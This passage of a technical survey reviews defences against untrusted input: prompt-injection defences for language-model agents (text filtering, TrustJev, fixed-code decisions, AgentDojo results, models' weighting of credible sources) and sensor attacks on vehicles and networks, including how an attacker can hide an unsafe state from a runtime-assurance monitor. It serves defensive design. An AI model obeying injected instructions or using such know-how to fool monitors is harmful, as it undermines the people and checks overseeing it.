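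| Delimiters and a warning | 1 | 9 | 11 |
| Filter for suspicious phrases | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Removing other customers' data | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Removing forbidden tool names | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| All of these combined | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Delimiters did not help overall, and the secret leaked more often with them than without. With so few runs, that increase could be due to the particular wording or to these very small models. The first test cannot show whether the defences work, because the undefended models never printed the marker. The zeros in the last row were also nearly certain in advance, because the combined defence deletes the strings that count as a successful attack.

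The better argument for removal is that someone can check it without knowing how the model works. Let q be the share of cases in which the forbidden text still reaches the model, and p the probability that the model then proposes the forbidden action. Let δ be the probability that it proposes the action without having seen the text, and r the share of forbidden proposals that a final check in code misses. Alpay and Alpay show that the probability of carrying out a forbidden action is at most

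r[qp + (1 − q)δ].

With q = 0.1, p = 0.4, δ = 0.001 and r = 0.05, this is about 0.2 per cent, compared with about 4 per cent without the final check. An auditor can count how often the filter and the final check fail, but p may change with every new model and every new attack. The filter also needs correct labels. In the tests, each line named its customer, but a real document may mix data from several customers.

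### TrustJev and the limit on evidence

Removing untrusted text doesn't work when the decision depends on it. In Xu and colleagues' example, a company refunds service fees of up to $5 automatically and sends larger claims to a person. The model has to read the customer's email to learn the amount, but should ignore any sentence in it about skipping the review.

TrustJev, published in October 2026, is a decision model, which chooses from a fixed list of options instead of writing text. It gives each option k a score

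zₖ = aₖ + rₖ, with |rₖ| ≤ β.

The policy score aₖ and the limit β depend only on the company's policy and the options, while the correction rₖ comes from the email. The network blocks attention from the policy tokens to the email in every layer, so an email cannot raise its own limit, much as a position source cannot raise its cap by reporting higher precision.

If the best option leads every other option by more than 2β on policy score, no email can change the choice. For example, with policy scores of 6 and 1 and a limit of β = 2, the worst email lowers the first score to 4 and raises the second to 3, so the first option is still chosen. If the policy scores are equal, the choice depends on the email.

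Training on pairs of inputs trains the model to change its answer when a fact changes, such as an amount going from $200 to $3, but not when an added instruction leaves the facts unchanged. Further training keeps the policy scores nearly equal when the policy can't decide the matter without the facts.

Xu and colleagues built TrustJev on a model with 0.6 billion parameters and compared it with 14 alternatives on three sets of tests. In the set with access codes and attacks written by people, it answered 91 per cent of legitimate inputs correctly and resisted 89 per cent of attacks. It scored above 99 per cent on both measures in the other two sets. Its combined score beat the best alternative's by only 0.57 to 1.05 percentage points. The gap was wider when each case faced the same 32 attacks. TrustJev resisted all of them in 95.8 per cent of cases, compared with 81.0 per cent for the next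 best method.

In another test, on real computer alerts with attacks added, TrustJev wrongly downgraded 2.4 per cent of serious alerts. Jev, a commercial decision model not trained for this task, downgraded 16.5 per cent. However, TrustJev also upgraded 2.4 per cent of ordinary alerts, while Jev upgraded none.

The mathematical guarantee covers less than these results suggest. It applied to every test input that the policy alone could settle, but to none that needed facts from the evidence. For refunds and invoices, resistance to attacks therefore comes from training, as in the methods that mark channels. The attacks also came from fixed collections, and nobody adapted them to TrustJev's responses. Xu and colleagues treat any change in the facts as legitimate, so a customer who falsely claims that a $200 fee was $3 gets the refund.

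### The model reads and fixed code decides

*TrustJev* uses the evidence to adjust a score. *Probabilistic Sensing, Deterministic Authority* (Besanson, 2026), also from October, rejects scores as a basis for the decision. In Besanson's design, the model reports only what a document says, and fixed code determines what follows from it.

Suppose an engineer needs approval to change a computer system, and the approval appears only in a written ticket. The model scores each possible reading of the ticket, such as "no approval recorded" or a particular date, but does not judge whether the approval is valid. Two thresholds turn each score into true, false or unknown. If exactly one reading is marked true, the system accepts it. Otherwise, the system treats the approval as unknown and the code denies the request. If the accepted reading is a date, the code checks whether it falls within the 30 days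 before the request.

Besanson forbids any weighted sum across fields. Suppose a payment system averaged its scores for three statements: 0.99 that the supplier is known, 0.98 that the goods arrived and 0.30 that a manager approved the payment. The average is 0.76, which would pass a threshold of 0.7 even though the manager probably did not approve the payment. If each field has its own gate, the approval stays unknown or false and the payment stops.

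If eᵢ is the probability of admitting a wrong value for field i, and uᵢ the probability that the field is unknown, then

P(changed verdict) ≤ Σ(eᵢ + uᵢ) and P(wrong approval) ≤ Σeᵢ.

Two fields with error rates of 1 and 2 per cent can therefore cause wrong approvals in at most 3 per cent of cases, even if their errors are related. The designer has to measure these rates on documents like those the system will process. Besanson tested Jev and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic, and neither gave scores that matched the true frequencies. He therefore set the thresholds on separate examples, aiming for at most 1 per cent false readings.

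The tests used artificial documents, some with missing or contradictory statements. Of 21,000 verdicts, 13 changed from deny to allow. All 13 came from three documents, each with a contradictory statement about the approval. In one, the approval had expired, but an added comment said the approval log was empty. Jev reported that no approval was recorded, and the rules allowed the request in that combination of circumstances.

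Fixed code can still be unsafe if its inputs are misread. In the larger of the two sets of rules, Besanson found that some combination of misreadings would lead to approval in 4,029 of the 20,040 situations that called for a denial. The contradictions were also random, whereas an attacker who could add comments to a ticket would choose them.

Wrong denials were the more common error. In that set of rules, when 30 per cent of the statements were missing or contradictory, the verdict changed in 10.7 per cent of cases with Jev and 14.7 per cent with Haiku, almost always to a denial. Haiku caused wrong denials in 6.4 per cent of cases even with clean documents, because no threshold could separate its scores for "no approval recorded". If unknown fields went to a person instead, the code would still settle 60 per cent of all cases automatically using Jev's readings and 41 per cent using Haiku's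 when 30 per cent of the statements were flawed.

This design works for the invoice with the wrong amount. The model correctly extracts €40,000 from the email, and the code compares this with the €4,000 in the order record and stops the payment. The designer chose the company's own record in advance as the credible source.

### Whether models give credible sources more weight

Many agents have no such record and rely on the model to choose which source to believe. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, in nearly 670,000 trials. They asked for a number, told the model that a named news site gave a different one, and asked again. When they compared a more reliable site with a less reliable one, the models moved further towards the more reliable site's number only 51 to 52 per cent of the time, compared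 with 50 per cent expected by chance. A site's popularity had about twice the effect of its reliability, though both effects were small. Larger and newer models did no better on this measure.

Asking the models to rate each site first slightly raised the correlation between a site's reliability and the size of the change, from about 0.03 to 0.09. The models' ratings correlated moderately with the reference scores (0.41), so part of the problem was that the models did not fully use what they could recall.

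In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested these two abilities separately. They gave models two conflicting reports with each source's record of accuracy, then swapped the records. For six of their 13 models, the table shows how often the model identified the source with the better record and how much the swap changed its choices.

| Model | Identified the better source | Effect of swapping the records |
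|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

A model can thus name the better source every time without using the difference in its choice, just as the network in the previous section received a trust flag but could not use it to change a weight. GPT-6 Sol's result does not contradict Ashkinaze and colleagues' finding, because Zhang and colleagues stated the records in the input, whereas the earlier test required the model to recall each site's reputation. Developers whose applications supply source records should therefore run this swap on the model they use.

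Weighing a source by its track record is also different from recognising that several reports rest on the same evidence. Changing whether reports rested on independent evidence moved GPT-5.4's choices by 70 points but GPT-6 Sol's by less than 1.

Language models can favour a repeated claim over one from a more credible source. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models conflicting facts about invented people and places. Most favoured governments and newspapers over individuals and social media users. But when the same social media post appeared twice, all 13 favoured it over the government source, and the probability of its answer rose by 30 points on average. Listing two agreeing users above a single copy of the text shifted that probability by only 6 points. An application can therefore reduce the effect by merging exact duplicates, but this misses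 reworded copies. Extra training combined with a prompt about credibility cut the effect by up to 79 per cent in one small model.

The wording of a credential also affects how models rank sources. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* reports that models often rank a source differently when its description gives its age in years instead of the year it was founded.

### The cost in completed tasks

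AgentDojo is a set of simulated office tasks, some with injected instructions in the data. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculates the results of its built-in defences on 76 tasks with GPT-4o, a model from 2024:

| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | not given | 67.1% |
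| Spotlighting | 40.2% | not given |
| Repeating the user's request | 25.4% | 82.9% |
| Classifier for injections | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| Selecting tools in advance | 6.5% | 69.7% |

The classifier reduced completed tasks from 51 to 32. *The Price of Safety* (2026) gives false alarms as the cause of a similar drop in AgentDojo's original figures, from 69.0 to 41.5 per cent. Selecting tools in advance did not reduce the number of completed tasks here. A model picks the tools from the task description before the agent reads any data, so an agent that only has to summarise emails never gets the payment tool. That would not protect the agent that pays invoices, because it needs the payment tool.

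*AutoDojo* (2026) measured how much defenses reduce the completion of ordinary tasks on five models. Two filters, PIGuard and ProtectAI, reduced it by a quarter to a half because they also removed harmless text that the agent needed. Progent, which restricts tool calls with a policy that it updates during the task, reduced it by up to 7 percentage points. CaMeL protected best overall but reduced task completion the most on four of the five models, probably because it writes its program before reading the data and so cannot easily handle a request such as "do what the supplier's email asks".

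## Acting when inputs cannot be trusted

A vehicle still has to steer and brake when one of its inputs fails a check, and even an excellent check sometimes rejects genuine data. Ten cameras at 30 frames a second produce

10 × 30 × 3,600 = 1,080,000 frames an hour.

If the check wrongly rejects one genuine frame in a million, the vehicle loses about one frame an hour, and a fleet of 1,000 vehicles loses about 1,080. Attacks are rare, so almost every rejection the fleet's operator sees will be false. Tests of content usually reject far more genuine frames. Porter and colleagues set a false-alarm rate of 0.2 per cent for their rover's watermark test, and at that rate a single vehicle would lose 2,160 frames an hour.

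A MAC check accepts every intact frame as long as the key and counter are right, so it rejects legitimate frames because of problems such as electrical noise and lost synchronisation. Cena and colleagues judge the reliability of an authentication method by how likely it is to discard a legitimate message. They accept that a network will occasionally lose messages, but not that it should lose more because of a badly designed authentication method.

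A single rejected frame is therefore a poor reason for an emergency stop. If the failures were independent, one of the ten cameras would lose two frames in a row only about once in 106 years of continuous driving. A run of rejections is much stronger evidence of a problem, but a loose cable can cause one as easily as an attacker can.

### Four ways to respond

The vehicle can drop the frame, use it at reduced weight, hold the last good value, or stop. Dropping one frame does little harm, because the next arrives 33 milliseconds later. Reduced weight is appropriate for a reading that looks unusual but may be true, not for a frame with a wrong tag.

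The error from holding the last valid value grows with time. Suppose the gap to a van ahead is shrinking by 8 metres a second, and the van starts braking at 5 metres per second squared just as the valid data stop. The held distance is 27 centimetres too long after one missed frame and 10.5 metres too long after a second. If the vehicle instead assumes that the gap keeps shrinking at the last known rate, the error after a second is 2.5 metres.

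Control engineers face a similar choice when a network loses a command. They can apply zero or repeat the previous command, and *Formation Control in Multi-Agent Systems Over Packet Dropping Links* (2015) reports that neither is always better. In *Optimal control over Markovian wireless communication channels under generalized packet dropout compensation* (2025), applying zero had a lower average cost than applying 0.921 times the previous command, but gave less stable behaviour. In the same comparison, a controller designed for independent losses had the lowest average cost in 99.95 per cent of the samples, but those samples did not include a burst of 16 lost packets, the kind of loss an attacker would try to cause.

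The communication software can leave this choice to the application. According to the change history in AUTOSAR's *Specification of Secure Onboard Communication* (2024), it has been able to report a failed check to the application since 2018. The braking software can then respond differently from the dashboard software.

### How an attacker can exploit strict rejection

Forging a valid tag is hard, but an attacker can easily make the check fail by changing any part of the frame. *SoK: Kicking CAN Down the Road* (2025) explains that an attacker on a CAN bus can cause an error by flipping a single bit of another unit's frame. Repeated errors push the sender into an error state, and a flood of high-priority messages can keep other units off the bus. A unit that notices someone else sending messages in its name can broadcast an alert, but Cena and colleagues warn that attackers can also use such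 alerts to deny service.

A cautious planner can give an attacker the same power without any false data. Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) found in *Too Afraid to Drive* that cardboard boxes beside the road could make Apollo stop permanently. Apollo's planner added a 0.4-metre buffer to each obstacle and treated the lane as blocked if the remaining gap was narrower than the car, which was 2.11 metres wide. If a box stands 10 centimetres outside each edge of a 2.7-metre lane, each buffer extends 30 centimetres into the lane, leaving 2.1 metres. That is 1 centimetre too narrow, so the car stops, although it could pass between the boxes with almost 40 centimetres to spare on each side.

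Wan and colleagues' testing program found nine such faults in three planners from Apollo and Autoware, another open-source driving system. Seven could cause a permanent stop. The researchers confirmed examples in simulation and with sensor recordings from real vehicles, but did not attack a car on the road.

Stopping causes further trouble when many vehicles do it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across about a third of San Francisco. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) describes Waymo's driverless taxis standing at junctions with their hazard lights on. The taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests delayed the replies. Some stopped taxis blocked others, according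 to Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of disabled lights.

An attacker who made many vehicles distrust their inputs at the same time could overload a human fallback, as happened at Waymo without an attack. If 1,000 vehicles each request help every ten minutes and each answer takes 30 seconds, 50 people can keep up on average. If each vehicle requests help every minute, the company needs 500 people.

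### A learned controller with a verified fallback

In runtime assurance, designers decide in advance when a fallback should take over. An unverified primary controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the system. A monitor switches control to a simple, verified fallback before the system reaches a state in which the fallback could not keep it safe.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) begins with a case from May 2016 in which the primary controller was a student pilot. He passed out during a tight turn, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The aircraft's automatic system detected the coming collision, levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

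The monitor must switch while there is still time. Suppose the delivery vehicle is approaching a stationary van at 8 metres a second, its fallback brakes at 5 metres per second squared, and the brakes take a tenth of a second to respond. It needs

8 × 0.1 + 8²/(2 × 5) = 7.2 metres

to stop. At 6 metres it has not hit anything yet, but no controller with those brakes can prevent the collision. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that breaks no rule now, from the smaller safe set, which contains the states from which the controller can keep obeying the rules indefinitely.

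Engineers do not have to repeat the safety proof when they retrain the neural network, because the proof covers only the monitor and the fallback. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this design as a complement to testing and verification, because complete verification of realistic learned systems is still infeasible.

A weak fallback restricts the learned controller because the monitor has to intervene earlier. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) ease this restriction for mobile robots by choosing among several fallbacks as conditions change. Their system stayed safe when they injected faults. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the same idea to perception, with a simpler verified component beside the learned one.

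### When the monitor's own readings are false

A forged distance of 14 metres would keep the monitor from switching when the van was really 6 metres away. In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) worked out when a monitor can still guarantee safety. His example is a mobile network in which a learned controller shifts load between neighbouring cells, the areas that base stations serve. A load deviation of 1 in any cell means overload. Some measurements come from phones, which an attacker can own, and others are counters that the base station itself computes.

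The attacker can write any values on q fixed channels and can also influence the learned controller. Attackers who create real load and report it truthfully are a separate problem. In Al-Eryani's simulation, the monitor detected the load correctly, and the fallback could handle 2 extra sessions per period but not 5.

The learned controller may run freely while the load stays within a trigger level, which lies inside the region from which the fallback can recover. Al-Eryani assumes noiseless readings and a fallback that reacts at once, and proves that a monitor that waits until the system has passed the trigger level can guarantee safety if and only if the safety-relevant quantity remains observable after removing any 2q channels.

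This is the condition for secure state estimation by comparing sensors, applied only to the quantity that matters for safety. In the earlier example with a satellite position, a lidar position and a wheel speed, one false sensor could hide the vehicle's true position. But any one of the three sensors, read over time, gives the speed, so a monitor that only enforces a speed limit could tolerate one false sensor among them.

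Al-Eryani's main test network has six cells in a ring, six channels from phones and two counters. It tolerates one corrupted channel if no cell may overload, two if only one particular cell matters, and three if only the total load matters. When he repeated the comparison on 32 networks, considering only the total load raised the number of corrupted channels tolerated in 78 per cent of them, but never in networks that formed a one-way chain.

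If the condition fails, the attacker can make a safe history and an unsafe one produce identical readings, as in the earlier proof of the 2q condition. In the six-cell ring, Al-Eryani found a load pattern that shows on only four channels. The attacker drives the system along this pattern and cancels its effect on two of them. The readings then fit either a network heading for overload with those two channels false, or a normal network with the other two false.

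The attack also requires that the learned controller can push the system into the hidden pattern. The controller could not do this when only one or two cells in the ring were controllable.

### Trading safety against availability

Al-Eryani ran this attack for 30 steps against five monitors. A peak above 1 means that the network left the safe region.

| How the monitor decides | Highest load deviation | Fallback takes over |
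|---|---|---|
| Accepts the explanation that the attacker prefers | 52.9 | never |
| Fits one estimate to all readings by least squares | 0.770 | step 14 |
| Switches whenever the possible explanations conflict | 0.228 | step 5 |
| Switches when any possible state is beyond the trigger level | 0.580 | step 13 |
| As above, but uses the state from the start of its observation window | 18.5 | step 18 |

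Ordinary least squares stayed safe here, but it underestimated the load and has no safety guarantee. The monitor in the fourth row keeps a set of all the states that fit the readings, and switches away from the learned controller if the worst of them is too close to danger. It can't miss an unsafe state, because the true state is always in the set. It also interrupts the learned controller later than the monitor that switches at every conflict. The last row shows that the set must be kept current, because a state that seemed harmless a few steps ago may no longer be.

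However, the attacker can still force a switch to the fallback by driving the system to the trigger level. The attack then reduces availability instead of safety, which is an improvement only if the system can run acceptably on the fallback.

Earlier work supports parts of this argument. *Secure Set-based State Estimation for Safety-Critical Applications under Adversarial Attacks on Sensors* (2023) describes a set that contains the true state even if an attacker controls all but one sensor. But its proof that the set stays stable requires that fewer than half of the sensors are false, and if the set kept growing, the fallback would eventually stay on permanently. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) guarantees safety under the same 2q condition. If the system remains observable after the removal of any q sensors but not any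 2q, the guarantee holds as long as the filter can always find a safe command, which is generally hard to verify in advance.

### Channels that the attacker cannot reach

The 2q condition assumes that any channel may be false, but designers can often rule some out. A person with a phone cannot write to a counter inside a base station, so any false channels must come from phones.

If the trusted counters alone determine the state, any two different states produce different readings on at least one counter, and the attacker cannot hide the difference. The monitor can then ignore the phone channels, even if all of them are false. The table shows how many corrupted channels the six-cell ring tolerates.

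| Trusted counters | Do they determine the state alone? | Any channel may be false | Only phone channels may be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | yes | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | yes | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | yes | 3 | 6 |

With three counters, knowing which channels to trust raises the limit from two to six, which is every phone channel in the network. The mathematics is simple, since the monitor no longer needs the channels it protects itself against, but the result is useful for design because adding one trusted counter can help more than adding any number of phones.

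Whether three counters are needed depends on where they are placed. Two counters in neighbouring cells did better than two on opposite sides of the ring. Al-Eryani needed only two when a program chose the positions by repeatedly adding the most useful counter. The best positions would be different on another network, so a designer has to calculate them.

### Noise, model errors and the limits of the study

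Real readings contain noise, and two states may then be too similar to distinguish even if the 2q condition holds. Let v̄ be the largest possible noise over the observation window, τ₀ the load deviation up to which the learned controller should run undisturbed, and τ the level at which the monitor switches. The monitor avoids unnecessary switches exactly when

γ ≥ 2v̄/(τ − τ₀),

where γ measures how strongly the least visible safety-relevant change shows in the readings after the removal of the worst 2q channels. In Al-Eryani's example, γ is 0.913, τ is 0.3 and τ₀ is 0.2, so the noise must stay below about 0.046. More noise would lead to needless fallback, but not to an unsafe state. This holds only if the noise has a known limit. Gaussian noise has none, so the monitor will occasionally exclude the true state from its set, and the safety guarantee can then fail as often as that false rejection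 occurs.

Small errors in the model can make a system look much safer than it is. Al-Eryani fitted a model to 400 samples from his own simulated network, with an error of about 0.14 per cent. Under the exact test, the ring then appeared to tolerate three corrupted channels instead of one, because the error destroyed the symmetry that hides the dangerous pattern. The margin γ barely changed. When he counted only margins above 0.001, the fitted model gave the correct answer of one. Any claim about how many corrupted channels a system tolerates should therefore state the smallest margin its designer accepted.

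Errors in the attacker's model can also make the attack detectable. When the model was wrong by 1 per cent, the attack became detectable in 92 per cent of 400 random trials. At 0.5 per cent, the share fell to 76 per cent.

The study is a single-author preprint, and most of its numbers come from one simulated six-cell ring with a linear model. The attacker's channels stay fixed, and Al-Eryani leaves attackers who switch channels and the effects of a slow monitor to a companion paper that is still in preparation. The numbers should not be applied to a vehicle, but the argument about two identical histories still applies because it depends only on what the sensors can distinguish.

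### Monitors that read only messages

Some proposed monitors for networks of learned agents score each agent by how well its messages match what the others expect. Al-Eryani argues that such a monitor cannot tolerate even one corrupted channel, because all of its evidence is within the attacker's reach. He tested a score of this kind with five agents that honestly reported what they inferred from partly false measurements. No agent's trust fell below 0.48, although the network left the safe region at step 16 and the load deviation reached 35.1. The same score did lower the trust of an agent that was simply wrong, from 1.00 to 0.02.

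The limit of zero assumes that the attacker can reach every agent's evidence. If most vehicles at a junction have independent views and only one reports false data, methods such as MATE and SABER can still identify it. Their comparisons fail when the attacker shapes what all the vehicles measure. In that case, at least one well-protected sensor that the attacker cannot influence would help.

### Which channels to protect first

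A designer can start from the safety condition and look for the smallest set of channels that determines it. Those channels should get authentication and physical protection first. For a speed limit, one protected wheel-speed sensor may be enough. To stop before an obstacle, the vehicle needs its speed and the distance to the obstacle, so it also needs a protected lidar or radar. To stay in its lane, it needs a protected measurement of its position in the lane, which wheel speeds alone can't provide.

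A valid tag does not make a channel trusted in this sense, so the designer must also consider how an attacker could influence what the sensor measures. The monitor and the fallback should both work using only the protected channels. A fallback that needed an untrusted camera to find the roadside would fail just when the vehicle needed it.

The fallback can also be a lower speed instead of a full stop. If the protected sensors can confirm that the road is clear for a certain distance, the vehicle can drive at any speed from which it can stop within that distance. With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 5 metres per second squared, a clear distance of 20 metres allows about 43 kilometres an hour, and 5 metres allows 18. This prevents an attacker who interferes with only the unprotected channels from stopping the vehicle in a junction, although the attacker can still slow it down.
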